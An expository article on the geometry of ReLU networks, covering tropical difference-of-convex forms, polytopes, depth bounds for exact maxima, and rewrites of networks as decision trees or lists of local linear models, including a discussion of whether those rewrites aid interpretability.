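Each output of a MASO is convex in the layer's own input, but a composition of MASOs need not be convex. The exclusive-or network's output is 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) but 1 at their midpoint, so it is not convex. The output weight of −2 on h₂ causes this. If all weights after the first layer were zero or positive, each network output would be convex and could be written as a single max-affine spline.

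The affine maps of a deep network's regions don't determine its output unless we also know which region each map applies to. For example, the three maps of the exclusive-or network are 0, s and 2 − s. At s = ½ their values are 0, ½ and 3/2, and the network outputs ½, which is not the largest. To find the right map, we have to go through the layers in order and take the maximums one layer at a time.

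The account also doesn't predict whether the inputs in a cell have anything in common that a person would recognise, which depends on the data and on training. The one-hot code gives the index of the affine function that a neuron applied, and the power diagram gives the location and size of a cell. Both are exact for any weights, including random ones.

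## The network as a difference of two convex functions: the tropical account

The output of a deep ReLU network need not be convex, so a single maximum of affine functions may not be able to equal it. The difference of two such maximums always can. For the exclusive-or network, with s = x₁ + x₂, that difference is

$$f = \max(s, 0) - \max(2s - 2, 0).$$

According to *The Real Tropical Geometry of Neural Networks* (Brandenburg, Loho and Montúfar, 2024), mathematicians have known since at least 1970 that every continuous piecewise-linear function can be written as a difference of two convex functions. *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Naitzat and Lim, 2018) used this form to connect ReLU networks to tropical geometry, a branch of algebraic geometry that studies polynomials under a different arithmetic.

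### Arithmetic with maximums

In tropical arithmetic, adding two numbers means taking the larger, and multiplying them means adding them in the ordinary sense:

$$a \oplus b = \max(a, b), \qquad a \odot b = a + b.$$

So 2 ⊕ 3 = 3 and 2 ⊙ 3 = 5. The usual laws of addition and multiplication still hold. For example, multiplication distributes over addition because a + max(b, c) = max(a + b, a + c). The multiplicative identity is 0, since a + 0 = a, and the additive identity is −∞, since max(a, −∞) = a. Tropical division is ordinary subtraction. There is no tropical subtraction, because no x satisfies max(3, x) = −∞.

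The kth tropical power of x is kx, so the tropical monomial $c \odot x_1^{a_1} \odot x_2^{a_2}$ is the affine function c + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂. A tropical polynomial is a tropical sum of monomials, and so is a maximum of finitely many affine functions. A tropical rational function is a tropical quotient of two tropical polynomials, which in ordinary notation is a difference F − G of two such maximums.

Exponents in a polynomial are whole numbers, so Zhang and colleagues assume that the network's weights are integers (the biases can be any real numbers). They call this a mild assumption, because one can approximate real weights by fractions and multiply through by the common denominator. The difference form holds for any real weights, as the proof below shows.

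### The proof, one layer at a time

Suppose that a layer's outputs are F − G, where every entry of the vectors F and G is a maximum of affine functions of the network's input. This holds at the start, where the input x is x − 0. Let W and b be the next layer's weights and biases. Write W = W⁺ − W⁻, where W⁺ keeps the positive entries and W⁻ holds the sizes of the negative ones. The next pre-activation is then

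$$W(F - G) + b = \underbrace{(W^+F + W^-G + b)}_{H} - \underbrace{(W^+G + W^-F)}_{K}.$$

Splitting the weights by sign matters because a negative multiple of a maximum is a minimum. H and K contain only non-negative multiples and sums of maximums, and these are maximums again, because

$$\max_i p_i + \max_j q_j = \max_{i,j}\,(p_i + q_j).$$

Applying ReLU gives

$$\max(H - K,\, 0) = \max(H, K) - K.$$

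The larger of H and K is a single maximum over the terms of both, so the layer's output again has the form F − G, with max(H, K) as the new F and K as the new G. The same argument applies to every hidden layer, and the linear output layer gives H − K.

In the exclusive-or network, all first-layer weights are positive, so after the first layer F consists of max(s, 0) and max(s − 1, 0), and G is zero. The positive output weight, 1, puts max(s, 0) into H, and the negative one, −2, puts 2 max(s − 1, 0) = max(2s − 2, 0) into K, which gives the formula at the top of this section.

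Zhang and colleagues also prove the converse, that ReLU networks can compute every tropical rational function. ReLUs can compute any maximum of affine functions, as the previous section showed, and the output layer can subtract one maximum from another. ReLU networks with integer weights therefore compute exactly the tropical rational functions.

The number of terms grows very quickly with depth, because adding a maximum of p terms to a maximum of q terms can give pq terms. For example, a network might have two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons, with five positive and five negative weights into each neuron after the first layer, including the output. For a first-layer neuron, F has two terms and G has one. For a second-layer neuron, H and K have 2⁵ = 32 terms each, so F has 64 and G has 32. At the output, H and K can each have 64⁵ × 32⁵ = 2⁵⁵ terms, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁶.

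Almost none of these terms affect F or G. Within an activation region, max(H, K) equals H for each neuron that is on and K for each neuron that is off, so F and G are affine there. This network has at most 56² = 3,136 regions with positive area, so at most 3,136 of the terms in each maximum are the largest over an area.

### Regions as corners of a polytope

We can find the terms that matter by plotting each term a·x + c as the point (a, c), with the slopes as horizontal coordinates and the constant as the height. The convex hull of these points is a polytope. A term is the strict maximum for some inputs exactly when its point is a corner on the upper side of the polytope. Each such corner corresponds to one region of the maximum.

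A network's output is a difference of two maximums, so we need a single convex function that bends wherever either of them does. The sum F + G works, because bends in two convex functions can't cancel when we add them. For the exclusive-or network, F + G = max(s, 0) + max(2s − 2, 0), which has four candidate terms:

| Term | Point (slope in s, constant) | Inputs where it is largest |
|---|---|---|
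| 0 | (0, 0) | s ≤ 0 |
| s | (1, 0) | 0 ≤ s ≤ 1 |
| 2s − 2 | (2, −2) | None |
| 3s − 2 | (3, −2) | s ≥ 1 |

The four points are the corners of a parallelogram. Three of them lie on its upper side and match the network's three bands. The fourth, (2, −2), lies below the edge from (1, 0) to (3, −2), which has height −1 at slope 2. This point's term, 2s − 2, corresponds to h₁ off and h₂ on, the pattern no input produces. The boundaries are at minus the gradients of the upper edges, which are 0 and −1, so they are at s = 0 and s = 1.

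F + G can have more regions than the network's output, because if F and G bend by the same amount along the same boundary, the bend cancels in F − G.

The steps of the layer-by-layer proof correspond to operations on these polytopes. Multiplying a function by a positive number scales its polytope. Adding two functions gives the Minkowski sum of their polytopes, which is the set of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other. Taking the maximum of two functions gives the convex hull of the two polytopes together. The polytope of a single ReLU neuron is a line segment, so with one hidden layer, H and K are Minkowski sums of segments, which are called zonotopes. The parallelogram above is the sum of a segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and another from (0, 0) to (2, −2).

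Zhang and colleagues work through a network with two inputs, five first-layer neurons and one second-layer neuron, whose incoming weights are 1, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The three positive weights make H a slanted box with eight corners, and the two negative ones make K a parallelogram. Seven of the box's corners are on its upper side, because the boundaries of the three neurons with positive weights cut the input plane into seven regions. Applying the second-layer neuron gives the convex hull of the box and the parallelogram.

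For m segments in general position, the polytope has the same number of upper corners as there are regions made by m hyperplanes in general position, so counting corners gives the one-layer formula again. Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper bound for deep networks by multiplying such counts over the layers, but they note that it doesn't improve on a bound others had already proved. Their method gives only bounds, and the hardness results of Stargalla and colleagues apply to any algorithm that counts exactly.

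### Decision boundaries

Suppose a network classifies an input as positive when F − G exceeds a threshold c. Zhang and colleagues prove that the positive inputs form at most as many connected pieces as F has regions. Within one region of F, F is affine and G is convex, so F − G is concave, and the inputs where a concave function exceeds a threshold form a convex set. The positive inputs in each region of F therefore form at most one connected piece. By the same argument, the number of negative pieces is at most the number of regions of G.

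With a threshold of ½, the exclusive-or network has one positive piece, the strip between s = ½ and s = 3/2, and two negative pieces. F and G have two regions each, so the network has exactly as many negative pieces as the bound allows.

On the decision boundary F = G + c. The two largest terms of max(F, G + c) are therefore tied there, so the boundary lies within the set where this maximum bends. (This assumes that F and G + c have no term in common.) Such a set is called a tropical hypersurface. For the threshold ½ the maximum is

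$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; s,\; 2s - \tfrac32\right),$$

which bends at s = ½ and s = 3/2, exactly the two lines of the decision boundary. The match is not always exact. With a threshold of −1, the maximum is max(0, s, 2s − 3), which bends at s = 0 and s = 3, but the network's output equals −1 only at s = 3.

Brandenburg and colleagues apply the same tools to the space of parameters. A linear classifier labels a point p by the sign of w·p + b, so each data point defines a hyperplane w·p + b = 0 in the space of all (w, b). These hyperplanes cut the parameter space into regions, much as neurons cut the input space, and each region corresponds to one labelling of the data. A path connects any two regions, and each step along it brings the labelling closer to that of the destination. If some linear classifier labels the data perfectly, the number of errors can therefore fall at each step along a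 path from any starting point.

That fails for differences of convex functions. Brandenburg and colleagues prove that the parameters with at most a given number of errors can form several disconnected sets. Exclusive-or gives a simple example with the classifier −max(ℓ₁, ℓ₂), where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are affine. To label the four corners correctly, at least one of ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ must be positive at (0, 0), at least one must be positive at (1, 1), and both must be negative at the other two corners. No single affine function can be positive at both (0, 0) and (1, 1) and negative at the other two, so one function must be positive at (0, 0) and the other at (1, 1). No continuous change of the parameters leads from one of the two possible assignments to the other without causing an error on the way.

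The two assignments in this example give the same set of classifiers, since swapping ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ doesn't change the output. The result also concerns error counts, whereas training usually minimises a smoother measure, so it doesn't show that gradient descent would get stuck.

### How many layers an exact maximum needs

The polytopes have been most useful for studying how many hidden layers a ReLU network needs to compute a given piecewise-linear function exactly, if its layers can be arbitrarily wide. One hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, but exact computation can require more.

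*Toric Geometry of ReLU Neural Networks* (Fu, 2025) gives a complete test for whether a single hidden layer can compute a given function when the network has rational weights and no biases. Toric geometry builds geometric spaces out of cones, and the regions of a network without biases are cones. The test extends every crease of the function to a full hyperplane. A single hidden layer can compute the function if and only if the change in slope is the same all along each hyperplane.

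The function max(0, x, y) fails this test. It has a crease along the line x = 0 where y is negative, but where y is positive it equals y on both sides of the line. Two hidden layers are enough, and Fu's example uses only four neurons. The first layer computes max(0, y), max(0, −y) and max(0, x − y). Then max(0, y) − max(0, −y) + max(0, x − y) equals max(x, y), and a ReLU in the second layer gives max(0, x, y). The maximum of three numbers reduces to this case if we subtract one from the other two, so it also needs two hidden layers, as Mukherjee and Basu had proved in 2017.

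For longer lists, the obvious method is a knockout tournament. Each hidden layer compares the remaining numbers in pairs and keeps the larger of each pair, so n numbers take ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers (log₂ n rounded up). Wang and Sun showed in 2005 that every continuous piecewise-linear function of n inputs is a sum of maximums of n + 1 affine functions, each with a plus or minus sign. Any depth that is enough to compute the maximum of n + 1 numbers is therefore enough for every such function.

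Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured in 2021 that the tournament is optimal. Several groups proved this under extra conditions, such as integer weights. Grillo, Hertrich and Loho (2025), in *Depth-Bounds for Neural Networks via the Braid Arrangement*, proved that computing the maximum of five numbers takes three hidden layers if the network's functions can bend only where two of the inputs are equal. *How Many Neurons Does it Take to Approximate the Maximum?* (2023) noted that, without such conditions, nobody had found a function that needs more than two hidden layers.

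The conjecture turned out to be false. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, computed the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, using the formula

$$\max(x_1,\dots,x_5) = \tfrac12\left(P_1 + P_2 + P_3 + P_4 + Q - R_{13} - R_{14} - R_{23} - R_{24}\right).$$

Three of the nine terms are

$$\begin{aligned}
P_1 &= \max\bigl(\max(x_1, x_4) + \max(x_1, x_3),\; \max(x_1 + x_2,\, 2x_5)\bigr),\\
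Q &= \max(x_1 + x_2,\; x_3 + x_4,\; 2x_5),\\
R_{13} &= \max(x_1 + x_2,\; x_3 + x_4,\; x_1 + x_3,\; 2x_5).
\end{aligned}$$

The others follow by swapping x₁ with x₂, x₃ with x₄, or one pair with the other. Each term is the larger of two quantities that a first layer can supply, so two hidden layers are enough to compute it.

For the inputs 5, 1, 4, 2 and 0, the P terms are 10, 6, 9 and 7, Q is 6, and the R terms are 9, 7, 6 and 6. Every R cancels against a P or Q of the same value, which leaves P₁ = 10, and half of that is 5. The same happens for any inputs in which x₁ is the largest, and by symmetry the formula also works when x₂, x₃ or x₄ is the largest. When x₅ is the largest, all nine terms equal 2x₅. The lower bound of Grillo and colleagues does not apply to this formula because it compares 2x₅ with x₁ + x₂, so some terms bend where no two inputs are equal.

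Bakaev and colleagues then used this formula repeatedly to compute the maximum of n numbers with ⌈log₃(n − 2)⌉ + 1 hidden layers. For 11 numbers, they replace the long maximum with a combination of shorter ones, each with at most five entries. The first layer computes all the entries, and two more layers compute the shorter maxima. This takes three hidden layers in total, compared with four for the tournament. For 1,000 numbers, their method takes eight and the tournament takes ten.

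### Two hidden layers are enough

In 2026, computer searches found networks with two hidden layers that compute the maximum of up to 12 numbers, and Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, gave one for six numbers that a person can verify without a computer. Then Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, proved that two hidden layers are enough for the maximum of any number of inputs. Two hidden layers can therefore represent every continuous piecewise-linear function, so every deep ReLU network has an exact equivalent with two hidden layers.

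Their proof uses polytopes. Biases don't help a network compute a maximum, so we can drop the constants and plot only the slopes. The maximum of n numbers then corresponds to a simplex, the generalisation of the triangle to n corners. A network with one hidden layer can build differences of zonotopes. With two hidden layers, it can also build the convex hull of two zonotopes. Brunck and colleagues use only the simplest hulls of this kind, which join a single point to a parallelepiped (a slanted box in any number of dimensions), and call them paramids.

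Cutting a polytope into pieces costs no extra depth. If we cut the interval from 0 to 2 at 1, the functions of the two halves add up to the function of the whole interval plus the function of the cut:

$$\max(0, x) + \max(x, 2x) = \max(0, 2x) + x.$$

In one of their two proofs, Brunck and colleagues enlarge the simplex by a factor of n, move its centre to the origin, and cut it according to which coordinates are positive. For three numbers, this cuts a large triangle into three copies of the original triangle and three parallelograms. They then add and subtract many overlapping pyramids so that each piece's net count depends only on how many of its coordinates are positive. In the example, the net count is −2 for each small triangle and +1 for each parallelogram.

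A parallelogram is a sum of two segments, so one hidden layer can compute its function. The remaining term is −6 times the function of the original triangle, and dividing it by −6 gives the maximum of three numbers. For n numbers, the same argument leaves n! copies of the simplex, up to sign, plus terms that involve maximums of fewer numbers, which the network can compute by induction.

The result is recent, but there are good reasons to trust it. Two other groups proved it at about the same time. Brunck and colleagues also used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to generate a version of this proof that the proof checker Lean can verify, and they checked that its definitions and statements were right. They report that AI models contributed substantially to both of their proofs.

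The construction needs a very wide network. It uses n! × 2ⁿ⁻² pyramids before counting the smaller maximums, which is 960 for five numbers and about 490 billion for 12. Bakaev and colleagues need nine terms for five numbers, and the tournament needs only 11 pairwise comparisons, in four layers, for 12. Depth can still matter when width is limited, and *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) cites a lower bound by Safran for such networks.

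### Fractions in the weights

The two-layer theorem needs weights that can be any fraction. With integer weights, the 2021 conjecture is true and the tournament is optimal. Zhang and colleagues turned fractions into integers by multiplying the function by a constant. This preserves the function's shape, but a network with integer weights may be unable to divide by that constant again.

For example, without the factor ½, the nine-term formula has only integer weights, but it computes twice the maximum. Cheng (2026), in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima*, asks for the smallest positive whole number k such that two hidden layers with integer weights can compute k times the maximum. For six numbers, k is 2. For seven, it is either 2 or 6, but it is not known which.

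A related theorem by Averkov, Hojny and Merkert covers weights whose denominators contain only certain prime factors. If all denominators are powers of two, a network needs at least ⌈log₃ n⌉ hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers. Computers ordinarily store weights as such fractions, so a network with two hidden layers and weights stored this way cannot compute the maximum of ten numbers exactly, though it can approximate it closely enough for practical purposes.

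### Why the polytopes don't identify concepts

These results are about which functions an architecture can compute and how many regions it can have. The polytopes could help interpret a particular trained network only if their corners meant something, and there are two obstacles to that.

The difference form is not unique, as Brandenburg and colleagues point out. Adding the same convex function to F and G leaves F − G unchanged but can give the polytope of F + G more corners. Two identical neurons with output weights 1 and −1 would have this effect. Similarly, a neuron with output weight zero can add activation regions without changing the network's output.

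In each region, the network's template is the slope of F minus the slope of G. In the top band of the exclusive-or network, for example, the slope in s is 1 − 2 = −1. Ordinary gradient code already gives the −1, and the split into 1 and 2 depends on the choice of F and G. Fu partly avoids this dependence for networks without biases by assigning polytopes to the function F − G as a whole, but those polytopes describe the output, not the steps that produce it.

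The other obstacle, which also affects activation regions, is that networks can compute the same function through completely different steps. In a tournament, each intermediate value has an obvious meaning, such as the larger of x₁ and x₂. In the two-layer network of Bakaev and colleagues, the second layer compares quantities like max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂) and max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄), most of which cancel in the final sum.

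## Rewriting a network as a decision tree or a list of linear models

A decision tree sorts an input with a series of yes/no tests, and each path through the tests ends in a leaf that holds an answer. Many people regard small trees as the easiest models to understand, because anyone can see which tests led to an answer. In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) showed that a ReLU network is exactly equivalent to a decision tree and argued that the tree makes the network less of a black box. Aytekin acknowledges that others had already reached similar results for ReLU networks.

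### Building the tree

The tree tests the neurons one at a time, layer by layer.

1. The root tests whether the first neuron's pre-activation, w·x + b, is positive.
2. Both branches then test the second neuron, and so on to the end of the first layer. A first-layer pre-activation doesn't depend on other neurons, so all branches use the same tests.
3. At the end of each branch, the answers give the first layer's activation pattern. With that pattern fixed, every second-layer pre-activation is an affine function of the input, and these functions supply the next tests. They differ from branch to branch.
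4. The same step repeats for each later hidden layer. At a leaf the whole pattern is fixed, and the leaf holds the affine function that the network computes for that pattern.

A network with d hidden neurons gives a tree of depth d with $2^d$ leaves. A first layer of 64 neurons already produces $2^{64}$ branches.

In the decision tree for the exclusive-or network, with s = x₁ + x₂, the root tests whether s > 0 and both branches then test whether s > 1. Three of the four leaves hold the formulas for the bands: 0 (no, no), s (yes, no) and 2 − s (yes, yes). No input reaches the fourth leaf (no, yes).

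Both of these tests belong to the first layer, so the second doesn't depend on the first. The test for the second-layer neuron from earlier sections, which switches at s = ½ and s = 3/2, depends on their results. The test is s > ½ on the branch where 0 < s ≤ 1 and s < 3/2 on the branch where s > 1. The branch where s ≤ 0 needs no test.

Aytekin extends the construction to skip connections, convolutions, normalisation layers and recurrent networks, and also claims that it works for any activation function. But a smooth activation gives infinitely many branches at the first neuron, which Aytekin concedes "might not be a useful result".

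### Pruning by linear programming

Linear programming can find the leaves that no input reaches. Each answer along a branch is a linear inequality in the input. Before adding a neuron's test to the branch, we find the maximum and minimum of its pre-activation subject to those inequalities. If the maximum is zero or less, no input on the branch can turn the neuron on, so we drop the "yes" side. If the minimum is above zero, we drop the "no" side. In the exclusive-or tree, the largest value of s − 1 subject to s ≤ 0 is −1, so the branch with s ≤ 0 ends there and the tree has three leaves.

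Pruning while the tree grows avoids building the dead branches, and requires solving at most two linear programs per neuron for each surviving branch. But every surviving leaf is an activation region, so pruning can't reduce the number of leaves below the number of regions.

*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how much pruning can shrink the tree. The network has two inputs, two neurons in the first hidden layer and four in the second, so the full tree has 64 leaves. The first two tests cut the plane into quadrants. Where both first-layer neurons are on, the second layer's four boundaries make 11 regions. Where only one is on, the second layer receives a single varying number, and its four thresholds make 5 regions. Where both are off, the second layer receives a constant and makes no cut, which leaves 1 region. The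 pruned tree therefore has 11 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 22 leaves.

### The trees that Aytekin obtained

Aytekin converted two trained networks, each with two hidden layers of two neurons, into decision trees. Both networks used leaky ReLU, which has two linear pieces like ReLU, so the same construction applies. One network learned y = x² from 5,000 points between −2.5 and 2.5. The other learned to separate two interlocking half-moons of points in the plane.

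| | y = x², tree | y = x², network | Half-moons, tree | Half-moons, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves, full tree | 16 | | 32 | |
| Leaves after pruning | 5 | | 16 | |
| Stored numbers | 14 | 13 | 39 | 15 |
| Comparisons per input | 2.6 | 4 | 4.1 | 5 |
| Multiplications and additions | 2 | 16 | 8.2 | 25 |

The half-moon tree has an extra level because it also tests the sign of the output. Aytekin pruned branches with contradictory rules, such as x < −1.16 followed by x ≥ 0.32, which are easy to spot when there is only one input.

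The tree for y = x² gives a complete description of the network:

| Inputs | Output |
|---|---|
| x < −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| x > 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

Aytekin points out that the breakpoints are not symmetric around zero, so the network hasn't learned that x and −x have the same square. The two outer pieces continue as straight lines, so the error grows outside the training range. At x = 5, for example, the network outputs about 14.5 instead of 25. The formulas also give negative outputs near zero, about −0.23 at x = 0.11.

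Aytekin presents reduced computation as a second advantage of trees. For the half-moons, the reduction looks smaller than in the table. A test on two inputs takes two multiplications and two additions, so 4.1 tests take about 16 operations, compared with 20 for the network by a direct count. The tree also has to store the tests for every branch, and their number can double with each neuron.

Aytekin also suggests removing the leaves that no training example reaches and treating any new input that lands there as invalid. This can make the tree much smaller, but the pruned tree no longer matches the network everywhere.

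### Training trees through derivatives

An ordinary decision tree tests one input variable at a time. A tree that tests a weighted sum of inputs, as these do, is called an oblique decision tree. Oblique trees are difficult to train directly because each node has so many possible cuts. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, train a ReLU network instead and then convert it to a tree.

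A ReLU network can be built with one neuron per layer, where each neuron receives the original input and the outputs of all earlier neurons. The gradient of every neuron with respect to the input is constant within an activation region. A final function computes the answer from these gradients, so the answer is also constant in each region. With M neurons, the network is equivalent to an oblique decision tree of depth M with $2^M$ leaves, each holding a constant.

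In one of their examples, the first neuron has pre-activation x₁ − x₂ + 1 and the second has −4x₁ + x₂ + 4a₁ + 4, where a₁ is the first neuron's output. If the first neuron is off, the test for the second is −4x₁ + x₂ + 4 ≥ 0. If the first is on, the test becomes −3x₂ + 8 ≥ 0. The weights in these two versions of the test, (−4, 1) and (0, −3), differ by 4 times the first neuron's weights, (1, −1). The same rule determines how a boundary bends when it crosses one from an earlier layer.

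The trees are a restricted family because tests on different branches share weights. An unrestricted oblique tree of depth 12 over 2,048 inputs needs 4,095 tests, or about 8.4 million numbers, while the network needs about 25,000. Lee and Jaakkola argue that the restriction reduces overfitting.

A neuron that is off has a zero gradient, so gradient descent can't improve it. To avoid this problem, training starts with a smooth version of ReLU and gradually replaces it with ReLU itself.

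They tested the method on predicting molecular properties. In four classification tasks, the inputs were 2,048 yes/no features that record which chemical substructures a molecule contains. The scores below are AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Data set | Best other single tree | Lee and Jaakkola's tree | Random forest |
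|---|---|---|---|
| Bace | 0.734 | 0.839 | 0.869 |
| HIV | 0.636 | 0.728 | 0.796 |
| SIDER | 0.577 | 0.624 | 0.685 |
| Tox21 | 0.676 | 0.781 | 0.839 |

On a fifth task, predicting a number instead of a class, the gain was small, with an error of 1.508 against 1.530 for the best other tree. Random forests, which combine many ordinary trees, did better than the single trees on all five tasks. Sums of up to 512 of Lee and Jaakkola's networks matched or beat random forests on three tasks, but these networks kept the smooth activation and so were only approximately trees.

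The results show that the method trains accurate oblique trees, but they give little evidence about whether a chemist could use one, since each test can combine all 2,048 features. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies* (2023) translates a ReLU network directly into an oblique tree, without using the derivatives, and describes Lee and Jaakkola's procedure as more complex.

### OpenBox: the exact linear model for one input

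To explain one answer, we need only the leaf that the input reaches, which we can find by running the network once. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduces a method based on this, called OpenBox. It finds the affine map of the input's region and explains each class's score by the weights in that class's row of the matrix. Balestriero and Baraniuk call this row a template. OpenBox also removes the region's redundant inequalities and reports the weights of the remaining ones, which explain why the input belongs to the region.

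Repeating this over a training set, and adding an entry for each new pattern, lists the linear classifiers that the network applies to that data. The computation grows in proportion to the number of training examples, however many regions the network has.

Chu and colleagues applied OpenBox to 20,000 synthetic points in the plane and to two pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. Each pair had 8,000 training images of 784 pixels each. They also trained versions of the networks with weights constrained to be non-negative and mostly zero.

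| Data | Hidden neurons | Conceivable patterns | Regions in use | Regions in use, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 22 | 4,194,304 | 266 | 41 |
| Ankle boots and bags | 10 | 1,024 | 78 | 3 |
| Coats and pullovers | 10 | 1,024 | 23 | 18 |

On 600 test images from each pair, OpenBox reproduced the network's predictions exactly. LIME, a popular method, fits a simple model to the network's predictions on perturbed copies of an input. Its predictions were far off for coats and pullovers, and some of the probabilities it gave fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

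They also set the pixels with the largest weights to zero and measured how much the network's prediction changed. On both pairs, the pixels OpenBox chose changed the prediction more than the same number chosen by LIME. This is good evidence that the weights describe what the network responds to, although an image with some pixels set to zero may lie in another region, where the weights are different.

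But exact weights weren't always easy to read. For coats and pullovers, Chu and colleagues found the ordinary network's weights cluttered and possibly hard to understand. The constrained network's weights clearly highlighted the collar and breast of coats and the shoulders of pullovers, and test accuracy was almost the same (86.7% against 86.8%). OpenBox was equally exact for both networks, so the clearer weights came from the constraints on training.

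In the constrained network for coats and pullovers, a single region held 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, and its linear classifier got 89.4% of them right, or about 7,040. Even if that classifier got all the other images wrong, it would be right on 88% of the full set, compared with 84.7% for ordinary logistic regression, which is also a linear classifier. Most of the advantage must therefore come from a better linear classifier, and only a little from leaving the other 126 images to other regions. This doesn't support Chu and colleagues' suggestion that the network divides and conquers by setting aside a few difficult images so that one linear classifier can separate the rest more easily.

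For boots and bags, the largest region contained 7,988 of the 8,000 images, so the network applied the same linear model to almost all of this data.

### Listing and merging the models a data set uses

Sudjianto and colleagues' Aletheia toolkit makes the same kind of list and adds statistics for each region: how many training examples it holds, the average and spread of their true values, and how well its linear model predicts them. It also applies each model to the whole training set to test how it performs outside its region. To rank the input variables, it averages their squared weights over the regions, counting each region in proportion to its number of training examples.

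They tried it on four data sets, using 80% of each for training.

| Data | Training examples | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Linear models in use | Regions with one example or one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy wave | 1,600 | 1 | 160 | 64 | Not given |
| Two concentric circles | 1,600 | 2 | 160 | 530 | 84.9% |
| Boston house prices | about 405 | 13 | 40 | 155 | 52.9% |
| FICO credit data | about 7,900 | 35 | 160 | 7,423 | 98.2% |

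The credit network has 7,423 occupied regions, each with its own linear model, and about 7,900 training examples, so at least 93% of the regions must hold exactly one example. The linear model in such a region matches the network exactly there, but one example isn't enough to check whether the model's 35 weights and constant are right about credit risk. Sudjianto and colleagues call such models questionable and interpret only those from regions with enough examples.

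Their remedy is to merge regions:

1. Find each region's nearest neighbours, using the average position of its training examples as its centre.
2. Join neighbouring regions with similar weights and constants into clusters.
3. Attach any cluster with few examples, for instance fewer than 30, to the nearest large one.
4. Fit a new linear model to the examples in each cluster.

The house-price network reduced to six models and the credit network to one. Sudjianto and colleagues concluded that logistic regression is enough for the credit data. Before the reduction, many of the credit network's largest local models already had similar weights and predicted well over the whole training set, which suggested the same conclusion.

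The merged models are no longer equivalent to the network. They are fitted to data and can disagree with the network wherever their weights differ from the original ones. Sudjianto and colleagues also compute confidence intervals for the merged models and describe the result as "exact" interpretability, but those intervals apply to the simplified model and don't explain why the original network, with its 7,423 separate models, gave a particular answer.

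Other work suggests that many regions are redundant. Sattelberg and colleagues clustered the affine maps of networks trained on handwritten digits and kept much of the accuracy, though they don't yet consider their method usable for simplifying networks. *The Self-Simplifying Machine* (2020) uses a trained deep network to produce one with a single hidden layer that still performs well. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (2026), Barua, Ahmed and Begum keep the original regions and report that each input's exact contribution agrees with expert knowledge and existing explanation methods.

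### Does an equivalent tree make a network interpretable?

Aletheia's developers promised in a 2021 NVIDIA talk, *Interpretability for Deep Learning Models*, to show that deep ReLU networks are "indeed interpretable and self-explanatory". Aytekin similarly argues that networks are interpretable because they are trees and trees are interpretable. But people can read a tree when it has few leaves, short paths and simple tests, and the equivalence guarantees none of these. It holds for a network with random weights as much as for a trained one. Lee and Jaakkola also prove that a network of their kind can represent any oblique tree, so by the same reasoning trees would be as opaque as networks.

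The most obvious problem is the number of leaves, since even the small digit classifiers that Hanin and Rolnick studied can have more than a thousand regions on a single plane.

A single leaf can also be too complicated to read. In the image classifier that Fan and colleagues measured, writing out an average region takes about 1.3 million numbers, because each of its walls is a condition on all 784 pixels. Woods and colleagues recommend making the weights sparse so that each condition involves only a few inputs. They also suggest reporting the range of each input over the region, a much shorter description.

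The exclusive-or network shows a weakness in both forms of explanation. Suppose it answers "yes" when its output is above ½. To explain the answer for (0, 1), Woods and colleagues' method takes the region's inequalities, adds the condition for "yes" and removes whatever is redundant, which leaves ½ < s ≤ 1. But the answer is still "yes" for s up to 3/2, so the condition s ≤ 1 is not needed for the answer and only marks where h₂ switches on. The ranges are even less informative, because within the unit square the strip ½ < s ≤ 1 includes every value of x₁ and every value of x₂ from 0 to 1, so they exclude nothing.

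The paths of the tree are partly arbitrary too. In the exclusive-or network, we could test s > 1 first and s > 0 second. The leaves would be the same, but an input with s > 1 would need one test instead of two. The network computes both neurons at the same time, so the order of the tests in either tree doesn't match any order in the network.

Some leaves hold one training example or none. Sattelberg and colleagues note that networks typically have more regions than training examples, so most leaves of a full tree cover inputs that nobody has checked. Aytekin found empty leaves even in the half-moon tree, which has only 16 leaves.

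Explanations can also change abruptly between similar inputs. Chu and colleagues require a method to give similar explanations for similar inputs, but OpenBox guarantees this only inside one region. When they compared each sampled image with its nearest neighbour, the explanations were identical for only about half of the images. LIME did worse on this measure. The exclusive-or network is an extreme case. Its output is 0.99 at both (0.49, 0.5) and (0.51, 0.5), but the weights are (1, 1) at the first input and (−1, −1) at the second. The two explanations therefore give opposite answers to whether raising x₁ increases the output. Both answers are correct, since the output peaks between the two inputs, but neither reveals the peak.

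When a few regions hold most of the data, a reader can skip the rest. This can happen on small problems, but it depends on the network's size and training at least as much as on the data. In the boots-and-bags network, one region held 99.85% of the images, and the house-price network needed only six models after merging. But the Fashion-MNIST networks had ten hidden neurons and constrained weights. The credit data is also small and tabular, yet a network with 160 hidden neurons used thousands of regions for it.

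Where the reply holds, the list can still be useful for finding mistakes. Chu and colleagues used it to explain why the network confidently labelled one coat a pullover. The coat's scattered pattern matched more of the pixels that the network weights towards pullovers. An exact list can also show that a simpler model would be enough, as it did for the credit data.

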